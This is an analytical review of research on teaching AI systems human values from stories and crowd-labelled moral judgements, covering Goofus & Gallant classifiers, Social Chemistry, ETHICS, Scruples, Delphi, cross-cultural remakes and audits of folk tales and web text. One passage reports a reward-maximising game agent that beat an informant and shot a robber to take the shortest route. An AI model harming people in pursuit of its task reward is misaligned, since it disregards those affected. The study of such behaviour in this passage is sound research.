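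Riedl responded to the problem of wicked heroes by arguing that stories usually punish their villains. In Robbery World, that punishment could be lost when the program matched story events to the 97 possible actions. When the researchers required a close match in wording, only three plots remained and the program found no match for anything the police did, so John got away with the money. With the loosest requirement, 2,936 plots remained, but many of the matches were wrong, and John earned credit for a series of unrelated events by showing Sally his gun.

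### A classifier that knows its comic

Each of the 1,387 sentences that Frazier and colleagues took from *Goofus & Gallant* already had a label, normative for Gallant and non-normative for Goofus, so they did not need to merge stories into a graph. They replaced the two names with pronouns so that a model could not infer the label from the name, and used half the sentences for training and half for testing.

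The best model was BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text. Before any training on the comic, BERT matched the comic's labels for 61.4% of the test sentences. After further training on the comic (fine-tuning), it matched 90.8%. Twenty human participants matched 81.8%.

BERT's higher score means that it predicted the judgements of one American magazine more accurately than the participants did. It does not show that BERT understood good behaviour better. The comic supplied the right answers, so if a participant thought that Goofus had acted reasonably, the scoring counted this as an error. BERT had trained on nearly 700 labelled examples from the same strip and could have learned its writers' habits, including their choice of words, while the participants had only their own ideas about how people behave.

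Of the sentences participants called normative, 92.5% described Gallant's deeds, but participants recognised only 76.8% of his deeds as normative. The wording of the question may explain why they missed the rest. Participants judged whether behaviour was surprising, the same procedure the researchers later used to label the transfer tests. A child who does the washing-up without being asked is behaving well, but many parents would be surprised.

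Participants may also have been careless, or have missed the context that the rest of the strip supplies. If many of them rejected the same labels, the sentences with those labels might show where the magazine's norms differ from its readers', but Frazier and colleagues give only the totals. They also report a Matthews correlation of 0.277 for the participants, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. If the other human figures describe everyone's pooled answers, the correlation should be about 0.65. At least one of the published numbers is probably wrong, so the nine-point gap between BERT and the participants is best treated as approximate.

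### What remained in the transfer tests

Frazier and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything that applied outside the comic. They tried it on the events from the 1928 handbook *Plotto* and on the science fiction summaries, which cover series such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*, after discarding most of both collections.

| | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 1,462 | 4,592 |
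| Kept after selection by hand | 900 | 800 |
| Kept after consensus filtering | 555 | 445 |

Frazier and colleagues removed 562 racist or misogynistic events from *Plotto*, though they describe it as containing "several". The norms of 1928 and those of a modern children's magazine probably differ most on these events, so the labels given by a program trained on the comic might have been revealing. It is understandable, though, that nobody wanted to ask crowd workers to rate them.

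Each event received five votes on two possible labels, so the 345 *Plotto* events that the consensus filter removed must all have split the workers three to two. The stricter rule for science fiction also removed events that split them four to one. The final scores therefore measure how the model does on events that most people find easy to classify.

Even the easy events were not always about right and wrong. One of the researchers' examples of normative behaviour is that Kenobi and Skywalker "traveled back to Coruscant to report what had occurred". Workers who were asked about surprise would naturally label this normative, but it is hard to say which value it expresses, except perhaps conscientiousness.

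The best results on the remaining events look less impressive when compared with those of a program that gives every event the more common label. Readers can calculate that program's score from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same label every time | about 74% | about 63% |
| Best model trained only on the comic | 74.1% | 73.1% |
| Best model after further training on the new texts | 83.8% | 87.4% |

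On *Plotto*, the model trained only on the comic was no more accurate than a program that always gives the same label. It had still learned something, because its errors were spread over both labels and its Matthews correlation was 0.338, while such a program would score 0. On science fiction, the best model trained only on the comic (XLNet, an alternative to BERT) did clearly better than that program. Further training brought larger gains, but the models were then also learning from the new workers' labels, so those scores are weaker evidence that the comic's norms carry over to other stories.

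### Steering an agent with the comic's norms

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) later used the classifier to guide agents in three small text-based games. A normative prior is a model that biases an agent towards actions that fit a society's norms, whatever its task. The agent earned points for the task, and a written description of each action went to the classifier. In two designs, the classifier's output raised or lowered the points. In another, called policy shaping, it changed how likely the agent was to choose each action.

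In one game, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery. An agent trained only to maximize points took the shortest route, which involved beating an informant and shooting the robber. The two designs that adjusted the points almost always took the longer, peaceful route. In another game, a post office clerk was rewarded for stamping forms and missed a chance to earn that reward whenever it stopped to help someone. There, only policy shaping made the agent noticeably more helpful, and the agent's task score fell to about 40% of the highest observed.

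The third game, set before a children's sports match, was supposed to be the easiest because it most resembled the comic. Two of the steered agents took "normative" actions about 40% of the time. But Al Nahian and colleagues define a normative action as one that the task doesn't require and that doesn't make it fail, which, taken literally, would include teasing one's teammates.

The classifier itself was not much help in telling the difference. These are its average scores for some of the actions in the three games:

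| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The model tended to rate mockery favourably and walking south unfavourably. Crowd workers had written the descriptions it rated, and some of them may have made annoying one's teammates sound like friendly banter. Wording did affect choices in the superhero game, where one design mostly chose peaceful actions with two sets of descriptions but mixed peaceful and violent ones with a third, although the available actions were the same each time. Since a change of phrasing within English can have this effect, problems are likely when descriptions come from people with other ideas of what is polite to say.

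### Could another culture's stories replace the comic?

Al Nahian and colleagues call the classifier's norms "Western culture-aligned" and do not claim that they are universal. Like Frazier and colleagues, they say that a model trained on another society's texts could replace this one. This seems technically possible, since the method does not depend on *Highlights*.

Those texts are harder to find, and Al Nahian and colleagues concede that collections like the comic are uncommon. A society without one would have to pay people to label its stories, and what the model learned would then depend on who those people were. Even an exact equivalent of the comic from another country would teach the manners its editors wanted children to have, which adults there may not practise or agree with.

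The method also has no way to reject a bad set of norms, so someone has to judge the texts before the machine learns from them. Frazier and colleagues warn that anyone who swapped the labels could train a model to prefer Goofus's behaviour. According to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), Riedl asked at a workshop that year who would decide what such agents read.

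## Large datasets of crowd-labelled moral judgements

*Goofus & Gallant* yielded only a small dataset, and few magazines print anything like it. In 2020, researchers began collecting hundreds of thousands of moral judgements from online forums and paid crowd workers. Three of the best-known collections, Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Scruples, drew on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The strangers often disagree, and the three teams dealt with this in very different ways.

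### Social Chemistry 101: rules of thumb

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started with 104,000 situations, each a sentence or a title. About 30,000 were titles of posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and 32,000 came from a Reddit forum for confessions. Another 30,000 were sentences from a collection of simple everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

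Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" about it, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule joins a judgement to an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Rules for the same situation can support different conclusions. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included one against injuring people, one against stealing and one saying it is OK to want revenge. The workers wrote 292,000 rules in all.

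There were only 137 workers, of whom 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. The instructions also reflect those norms. One of the model answers given to workers was "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores", a rule that would be unnecessary in a country without tipping.

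Most rules had only one labeller, who estimated what share of people would agree with the rule, on a scale from under 1% to over 90%. This lets a controversial rule stay in the dataset, flagged as controversial. But the estimate is one person's guess about other people's opinions, and the question did not specify which people. The instructions gave "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example of a rule that about half of people accept, which is a reasonable guess for the United States but a poor one for many other countries.

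The researchers gave each of 400 rules to 50 workers to see how much these guesses varied. Women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-voting states tended to expect more agreement, though the effects were small. The test could show little about differences in moral judgement, because workers had to record the verdict stated in the rule instead of giving their own.

*Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which reused the data, reports that many of the forum situations had only a few rules, and that most of these situations had rules supporting only one side. The researchers added rules for the other side by replacing the judgement words with their opposites. This gives a model both answers to learn from, but no person had proposed the added rules.

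Forbes and colleagues also trained a model on the dataset and had it write rules for 50,000 political headlines. The rules involved care and fairness slightly more often for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and loyalty and sanctity slightly more often for those from right-leaning outlets. This pattern fits earlier work on Moral Foundations Theory, and the researchers say it strongly supports that work, but none of the correlations between a foundation and an outlet's politics was larger than 0.05.

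### ETHICS: clear-cut cases only

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that were meant to be ones hardly anyone would dispute. Four of its five parts are based on ideas from moral philosophy: justice, duty, virtue and happiness. In the virtue part, for instance, a model is told that Eric held the lift door for a running man, and must identify that "polite" fits him and "rude" does not. The fifth part covers commonsense morality and labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

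Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote most of the scenarios, and the researchers collected data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers threw out scenarios with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from Reddit, and the researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of voters agreed. They also avoided asking about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed posts that were highly political or sexual.

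This is consensus filtering on a much larger scale than in the *Plotto* experiment. It makes the test clean, because a model that disagrees with a label is probably mistaken. But the "shared human values" of the title are shared partly because the researchers discarded the items on which their own labellers disagreed.

One check was made outside the three countries. Annotators in India gave the expected answer on 93.9% of the commonsense test items, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a sign of some disagreement between cultures. The mismatches might equally be careless slips by people answering hundreds of easy questions. More importantly, the Indian annotators saw only items that had survived the filter. Their score suggests that people across cultures agree on the easy cases, but it cannot show how they would have judged the discarded items, where one would expect cultures to differ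 most.

Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 contested Reddit posts to test whether models trained on clear cases would be less certain about contested ones. They measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen contested post than about a randomly chosen clear one, so chance would give 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%, which suggests that training on clear cases had taught them little about which cases people disagree on.

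### Scruples: keeping the votes

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) keeps the disagreement among the people who judged each post. It contains 32,766 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and about 627,000 verdicts from people who replied. A reply could blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one post, the author had shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak, which a friend thought was rude, and all seven voters sided with the author.

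Lourie and colleagues wanted real anecdotes because of the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme had described, but the forum has its own reporting bias. People post when someone has objected to what they did or when they feel guilty, so the forum contains many quarrels with flatmates and few cases that everyone takes for granted. Posters also tell only their own side, which may help explain why 54% of the verdicts blamed the other person and only 30% blamed the author.

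The votes are a rough measure of opinion. Half the posts had eight votes or fewer, and a six-to-two split could easily have been different with another eight voters. The votes reflect the views of English-speaking Reddit users who choose to judge other people's disputes, and the data doesn't include their countries.

Keeping the votes allowed the researchers to train a model in an unusual way. An ordinary classifier gives each verdict a single probability. If it gives "the author is wrong" 50%, it may be confident that voters will split evenly, or it may have no idea what they will say. To separate the two, Lourie and colleagues had the model predict a range of possible splits. Suppose there are only two verdicts. The model outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, which define a probability distribution (a Dirichlet distribution) over the share of voters who will choose the first verdict.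 The average predicted share is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = *b* = 50, the average is one half and the distribution is bunched tightly around it, so the model gives a high probability that the question is divisive. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, the average is still one half, but most of the probability lies near 0 and 1. The model then predicts that voters will be close to unanimous, with either verdict equally likely.

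Models trained on all the votes predicted new votes slightly better than models trained on the majority verdict. The best type of model's error fell from 1.043 to 1.027, on a scale where a model that gives all five verdicts the same probability gets 1.609. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of 0.735, because someone who knew exactly how opinion was divided still couldn't be sure how the next person would vote.

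The team also built a set of 10,000 paired actions, called Dilemmas, and had five Mechanical Turk workers choose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a flatmate's scrambled eggs. Before hiring the workers, the researchers used a program to rate their reliability by how well they agreed with each other. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it could also exclude a careful worker with unusual values.

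The three methods would treat the same post differently. If 60% of voters blamed the author and 40% blamed somebody else, Lourie and colleagues would record the split. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave the post out of their main dataset. Forbes and colleagues would ignore the votes and ask an American worker to write rules about the post's title.

### The Norm Bank and Delphi

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI combined material from all three datasets and others into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which held about 1.7 million judgements, mostly by crowd workers in the United States. A rule like the one about the blender would become an action, "running the blender at 5am", paired with the verdict "It's rude". The researchers used the Norm Bank to train Delphi, a model that answered moral questions from the public on a website.

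Posts from "Am I the Asshole?" reached Delphi by at least two routes, through the rules in Social Chemistry and the pairs in Scruples. The Norm Bank's sources are therefore less varied than its number of component datasets suggests. Delphi also gave only a single verdict, so users couldn't tell a nearly unanimous judgement from a narrow majority.

### Whose judgements do the labels match?

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, tested Social Chemistry and Delphi against the opinions of volunteers around the world. They chose 300 situations from Social Chemistry, favouring those likely to divide opinion, and put them on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn something about themselves. For this test, 612 volunteers rated how acceptable the situations were. (A parallel test on hate speech brought the total to 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries.)

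The researchers averaged the ratings within each demographic group and calculated how closely the averages followed the dataset's labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. They did the same for the outputs of Delphi and of GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. These are the results by the part of the world where volunteers had lived longest:

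| Where volunteers had lived longest | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
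| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, but "Western" does not describe their results very well. Social Chemistry's labels matched volunteers from English-speaking countries best, but the match with volunteers from Confucian countries was only 0.01 lower, and well above the match with those from either Protestant or Catholic Europe. Delphi's best match was with volunteers from the Baltic countries.

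The number of ratings also matters. Volunteers from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per situation, while those from Latin America supplied fewer than one. An average of 28 ratings is much more stable than a single rating, so it generally correlates better with other measures. The English-speaking group had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51. If that is roughly the reliability of a single rating, a group with exactly the same views but only one rating per situation should score about 0.55 instead of 0.76. The African and Islamic group scored 0.54, so its lower match could be almost entirely noise.

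Noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. Non-native English speakers supplied about seven ratings per situation, enough for a fairly steady average. By the same rough calculation, they should have scored about 0.73 if they shared the native speakers' views, but they scored 0.62. Some of that gap may be cultural, and some may come from reading brief English sentences without context. The volunteers also differed on particular items in ways that noise alone probably doesn't explain. For example, women rated "Telling a woman what to do" much lower than men did on average.

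A correlation also ignores differences in severity. If everyone in one country judged every action one point more harshly than the labels, the correlation would still be perfect. Because the volunteers chose to take part and all had internet access, those from poorer countries may not be typical of people there. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that participants selected themselves and that some groups were very small, and they warn that averages can hide variation within a group.

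The comparison with GPT-4 helps explain why Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 had no special training on the Norm Bank for this test, yet it matched most groups' judgements at least as well as Delphi did. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers used Delphi's probabilities but GPT-4's chosen categories. Once general models could do this, there was less reason to build a separate one for moral verdicts. Researchers still use the older datasets, chiefly to test models and as source material or templates for new datasets. High scores on them are now harder to interpret, because the datasets have been public for years and the answers may have been in later models' training data.

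### Does averaging opinions produce ethics?

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), which grew out of a response to Delphi, Talat and colleagues object that averaging a crowd's judgements does not yield ethics. The labels record what some people thought about an action, but a model's answer of "It's wrong" reads as a claim that the action is wrong. Their objection would apply even if the model's answers perfectly matched the judgements of people everywhere.

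Part of the objection is the perspectivists' point that merging labels hides minority views. Santy and colleagues advise against averaging annotations, borrowing the phrase "tyranny of the mean" from Talat and colleagues. Soft labels, or a model like the one built for Scruples, would solve much of this problem.

The rest of the objection would remain even if there were no minority. In a society where everyone accepted child labour, annotators in a flawless survey would label it acceptable, and adding more annotators would only make the result more precise. Defining morality as whatever a whole society agrees on would not answer the objection, because no dataset comes close to consulting a whole society, and usually fewer than ten people judge each item.

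Delphi's creators replied that they had meant to describe people's judgements, not to tell anyone what to do. In their 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they say that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledge that its cultural awareness is limited. They also draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics could start from people's judgements about particular cases and work towards general principles. Following this idea, they propose combining what a model learns from the crowd with explicit moral constraints.

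The narrower description answers much of the criticism. A forecast of American opinion can be accurate or inaccurate, and nobody has to treat it as moral advice. However, "It's wrong" doesn't sound like a forecast, and many visitors to the website probably didn't read it as one. The appeal to Rawls is weaker. Rawls meant the considered judgements of informed and impartial people, and a crowd worker's quick verdict on a one-line situation probably doesn't qualify. Explicit constraints might correct some of the crowd's mistakes, but somebody would have to write them, and learning from text was supposed to make that unnecessary.

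The objection is stronger against some of the three older datasets than others. Forbes and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues both present their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and say that their commonsense test measures knowledge of what *should* be. Strictly, it measures knowledge of what English-speaking workers and Reddit users thought should be, although the difference hardly matters for items like breaking into a building.

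### Remakes in other languages

If a team repeats the method behind one of these datasets in another country, the differences between the two versions should reveal something about the people who wrote and labelled them. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) comes closest to such an experiment. It rebuilds ETHICS in Japanese, with about 78,000 examples in the same five areas.

Workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site wrote every example from scratch instead of translating the English items, so there is no list of items that proved impossible to translate. This avoids filling a Japanese dataset with American situations, but it makes comparison with the English items harder, because the situations changed along with the writers and labellers. To isolate the effect of the labellers, somebody would have to show the same items, carefully translated both ways, to annotators in both countries.

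American writers would have been unlikely to come up with some of the new items. The behaviour judged wrong in these items includes throwing a stone into an offering box of the kind common at Japanese shrines, singing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a superhero cartoon for small children, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, and taking a child to a public bath to practise the flutter kick. An American could work out the objection to each of these but might not think of the situation.

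Three or four other workers checked each example and its label. The researchers took the majority view and excluded examples on which the checkers were split, as ETHICS had excluded items with low agreement. They also told writers of the commonsense items to avoid abortion, the death penalty and euthanasia. The Japanese version therefore leaves out contested cases, as the original does, and probably understates how much Japanese people disagree with one another and with Americans.

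Agreement among the checkers depended heavily on the question:

| Part of JETHICS | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Duties that come with a role | 0.78 |
| Impartial treatment | 0.78 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.74 |
| Excuses for refusing a request | 0.61 |
| What people deserve | 0.61 |
| Virtues and vices | 0.59 |
| Which situation is happier | 0.18 |
| Overall | 0.61 |

Agreement was notably low for happiness, with a kappa of 0.18. In one item, workers had to decide whether dry air brings more happiness by drying the futon faster than by making one thirsty. Takeshita and Rzepka suggest that agreement was low because workers judged by their own idea of well-being. In ETHICS, workers ranked situations from the viewpoint of a typical person in the United States, which is easier to agree on because people with different tastes may have similar ideas of the typical American. If the checkers nearly always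 approved the writer's label, that imbalance may also have lowered the kappa.

Takeshita and Rzepka say the low kappa does not compromise the dataset's quality, because they removed the items with significant disagreement. That is fair if the aim is a test with clear answers. But a model trained on the remaining items would learn which comforts nearly everyone prefers, not that people differ about the others.

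*Histoires Morales* (2025) is a French version of Moral Stories, an English collection in which each story contrasts a moral action with an immoral one. Its makers translated the stories, then adapted them with the help of native speakers where they found that French and American customs differ, as with tipping. Because most of each story stays the same, these changes are easier to trace to particular customs than differences in a dataset written from scratch.

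The best-known Chinese collection, *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (Guan, Liu and Huang, 2022), gathered moral stories that people had written in Chinese and in English, rather than remaking an earlier dataset. The paper also tested whether models could connect each plot with its moral. Comparing the Chinese and English stories would be a poor test of cultural difference, because they would differ in many ways besides their writers' values.

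Takeshita and Rzepka also tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Given eight examples, it produced the expected answer on 94.3% of the Japanese commonsense items. Its mistakes included the *Anpanman* song and the flutter kick, and the researchers take some of its errors as evidence that it lacked a feel for Japanese norms. It also judged it wrong to recommend sweet and sour pork to a colleague with a shrimp allergy, and to go shopping in midsummer *without* leaving a child in the car. Those two errors are misreadings, and the model might have made them in English too.

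## What audits find in story collections and web text

Forbes and colleagues could ask the workers who wrote Social Chemistry's rules where they had lived, but old stories and web pages seldom come with such details. To find out whose values these texts are likely to contain, researchers use audits, which count texts by origin and content without training a model. An audit can cover billions of pages, but researchers have to decide what ties a text to a place and what counts as expressing a value, and both decisions are difficult.

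### Counting value words in folk tales

Folk tales are an obvious place to look for a culture's values, since adults have long told them partly to teach children how to behave. For *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales*, Wu, Wang and Mihalcea (2023) gathered 1,925 tales averaging about 1,000 words, using only English text. They give the number of cultures as 27, but their results list 31, 19 of them European.

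The study measured values with a lexicon of 1,267 English words and phrases sorted into 49 values, such as honesty, wealth and respect. For each value, a program counted the matching words in a tale and divided by the tale's length. A 1,000-word tale with 20 words from the family list would score 2% for family.

The most common value was "Social", whose words include "mother", "father", "house" and "live". Tales from the Himalayas, Hungary and the Philippines scored highest on it, and those from Denmark, France and Greece scored lowest. Wu and colleagues conclude that folk tales across cultures emphasise human connection. That may be true, but many stories about people would be hard to tell without these words.

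The researchers found 229 statistically significant differences between cultures, about 1% of the 22,785 possible comparisons between pairs of 31 cultures on 49 values. They applied a strict correction for making so many comparisons, so few of the 229 are likely to be flukes, but they may have missed many real differences. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), a study of stories that language models wrote from proverbs, cites this work as showing "systematic regional variation" in how folk tales express moral values. The tests show that the tales differ in wording from place to place, but the cause could be the storytellers, the translators or the choice of tales.

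The results on gender are easier to interpret because pronouns are easier to count than values. The program found 3,853 male characters and 1,680 female ones. Words for family, marriage and children appeared more often near female characters, and words for wealth and careers more often near male characters.

Wu and colleagues also compared the tales with 260 English-language novels by authors from nine of the countries. Value words made up 4.64% of the tales and 3.99% of the novels. The researchers take this as support for the idea that folk tales exist partly to reinforce values, while novels mainly entertain. But Russian novels had more value words than Russian tales (5.91% against 4.91%), and Spanish novels had slightly more than Spanish tales. Many of the value words are ordinary words for relatives and homes, so the overall gap might only mean that novels cover more subjects.

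### A check against a survey

The researchers then asked whether the tales reflect what people in those countries value. Schwartz had surveyed teachers and students in many countries about cultural values, which describe a whole society and differ from his list of personal ones. Nineteen of the countries also appeared in the folk-tale collection. Wu and colleagues ranked these countries once by their survey scores and once by the value words in their tales, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which would be −1 if one were the exact reverse of the other. These are some of the strongest results:

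| Cultural value in the survey | Value words in the tales | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Affective autonomy (pursuing enjoyment) | Wealth | 0.65 |
| Hierarchy | Marriage | 0.52 |
| Harmony | Family | 0.41 |
| Embeddedness (belonging to a group) | Siblings | −0.64 |
| Hierarchy | Respect | −0.77 |

Countries whose tales used words from the respect list most often tended to score lowest on hierarchy. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the list includes words about honouring people and about elders.

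Most of the other correlations are weak evidence. Pairing the survey's seven cultural values with the lexicon's 49 values gives 343 combinations. With only 19 countries, about ten of these would reach a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, by chance. The correlation of −0.77, which contradicts the method, is the strongest result in the check because it is harder to explain as chance.

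Wu and colleagues suggest that personal and cultural values do not always match. Another possible explanation is the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described. Where everybody defers to elders, a storyteller may not mention it, or may show deference through a servant who bows and obeys, without using the word "respect". The survey and the tales also come from different times. Wu and colleagues counted Aesop's fables as Greek, so the comparison for Greece is partly between ancient fables and modern teachers and students. Whatever the explanation, a low count of respect words is poor evidence that a society cares little about respect.

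### Who wrote the tales down

Wu and colleagues took 788 tales from a professor's annotated collection and 880 from a website where users share tales in many languages. They describe these as the largest collections online, but both are mostly European. To widen the range, they added 257 tales from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts, using English-language books that covered Africa, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan and the Himalayas.

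China had two books and each of the others had one. The book for Africa was *West African Folk-Tales*, and the one for the Himalayas was *Simla Village Tales*, named after the summer capital of British India. When one book represents a culture, the compiler's habits are easy to mistake for the culture's. A translator who often used the word "honour" could raise the score of every tale in the book, and a significance test that treats each tale as independent evidence would then show a difference between countries.

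Wu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, all the compilers and translators were professional folklorists who had devoted their lives to studying one culture. But Yei Theodora Ozaki, who compiled *Japanese Fairy Tales*, says in her preface that the stories are not literal translations and that she told them "more with the view to interest young readers of the West" than to serve students of folklore. She worked from a modern Japanese version that was itself a retelling. In a longer extract in the bookseller Nextory's listing for the book, she says that she followed her "fancy" in supplying local colour and once or twice borrowed an incident from another version.

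Ozaki knew Japan. According to Fairytalez's *Yei Theodora Ozaki*, she spent her teenage years there, and her father was one of the first Japanese to study in the West. But she chose her English words to please Western children, and the program counted those words. Richard Wilhelm, who compiled one of the Chinese books, fits the researchers' description more closely. He was a German missionary who lived in China for more than twenty years and translated several of its classics.

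The researchers acknowledge that no selection of tales fully represents a culture, and that they analysed English text because they lacked tools for measuring values in other languages. Someone building a value-learning dataset from the same books would have the same problem. Even if the tales were correctly labelled "Japan", a model might learn what Ozaki thought suitable for English-speaking children.

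### Why counting words cannot detect approval

The lexicon came from *Building and Validating Hierarchical Lexicons with a Case Study on Personal Values*, by Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea. A program grouped words with similar meanings, and online workers then rearranged the groups until they seemed logical. The researchers sought an arrangement that most workers preferred. If several rounds produced no majority, they accepted the most common arrangement and broke ties at random. People therefore disagreed about which words belong to which value before anyone applied the lexicon to a story, and the finished lists do not show where they disagreed.

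Wilson and colleagues tested the lists by adding a word from another category and asking people to spot it. The test checks whether the words in a list belong together, but a passage can use all of them without approving of the value. "He had no respect for his father" contains a respect word and a family word. In "Hansel and Gretel", the parents leave their children in a forest to starve, but every "mother" and "father" still counts towards the social values.

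Mockery can also make word counts misleading. Wu and colleagues counted moral words using a dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory, and found that Chinese tales differed significantly from others in their use of authority words. "Emperor" was one of the most frequent of these words. In Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", the emperor parades through the city naked while onlookers pretend to admire his outfit. Each use of "emperor" would count towards authority, although the story makes fun of people who defer to authority.

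In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) describe a later tool of this kind as a way to investigate "references to" values, which more accurately describes what word counts measure. A lexicon can still help dataset builders find passages about wealth or respect in a large collection, as long as somebody then reads them to see what views they express.

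### Where web text comes from

Large language models learn mostly from web pages and other modern text, which include very few folk tales. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) audited FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of training text that together hold 30.9 billion documents. Both collections sort pages by language. Language is a weak indicator of culture when people in Delhi, Lagos and Chicago all write in English, so the audit tried to link each page to a country or territory.

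The program inferred each page's region from its web address, using clues such as a ".fr" ending or "/uk/" in the middle of a company's address. It found a region for 25.61% of the documents, but with high confidence for only 7.71%. The largest group it identified was English-language pages assigned to Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. The United States probably has more, but American sites tend to use ".com", which isn't specific to a country.

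Even when a web address names a country, that country may not be the author's. Al Ghussin and colleagues cite an Egyptian recipe in Arabic that a French company hosts at a ".com" address. They compared samples of their region labels with the web server's location and with the region declared on the page. Among the high-confidence labels, 21.9% matched the server's location, 41.4% matched the page's declaration, and all three agreed in only 9.1% of cases. The researchers do not treat the mismatches as errors, because the three measure different things. But they warn against using the labels to infer where authors live or what culture they belong to.

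The amount of text varies enormously. Pages in Chichewa that the program linked to Malawi number just 546. In some regions, most of the text is in English:

| Region | Documents in English | Documents in the region's other main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 719.0 million | 0.3 million |
| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
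| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |

English is the everyday language of most Australians and of many people in the Caribbean, so much of their English text may well be local. But in Middle Africa, French and Portuguese are much more widely spoken than English, so a lot of its English text was probably written by outsiders or for them. A dataset builder who saw only the regional total might overestimate how well the people of Middle Africa are represented.

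A few websites can also supply most of the text from a place. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and region, and in 34% of them, a single website supplied more than half the documents. In 83 combinations, one website supplied every document, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translations. The folk tales have the same problem on a smaller scale, with one book in place of one website. A model trained on such pages may learn more from one site's owners than from the speakers of the language.

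### How well the web labels held up

The audit also classified the pages by subject. A program grouped documents from each place into topics and matched each topic to one of 14 cultural categories, including values, norms and morals, dialects, and relationships. A language model then reviewed nearly all the matches.

To check the results, two people independently chose the best category for each of 100 topics. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, which is low, and they could not agree on 15 topics afterwards. On the other 85, the first program's labels matched the people's choice 18.8% of the time, and the language model raised this only to 22.4%. Random guessing among 14 categories would match about 7% of the time. Some of the categories may be hard to tell apart. For instance, a topic about Christianity in the United States went under values, while one about US politics went under demographics.

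Al Ghussin and colleagues call their cultural findings exploratory for this reason. One finding is that all 266 combinations of a world region and a category have at least 50 documents. To test this, they kept each topic's label with a probability of 22.4% and otherwise replaced it at random, and the finding held in every one of thousands of repetitions. It is therefore reliable, but it hardly depends on the labels, because each region has so much text that almost any labelling would put at least 50 documents in every category.

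An earlier version of the audit found large gaps, including the whole Caribbean, because it used only a small sample of the English pages. Adding the rest increased the amount of English text from these regions about fiftyfold and closed the gaps, but the amount of text in other local languages stayed the same.

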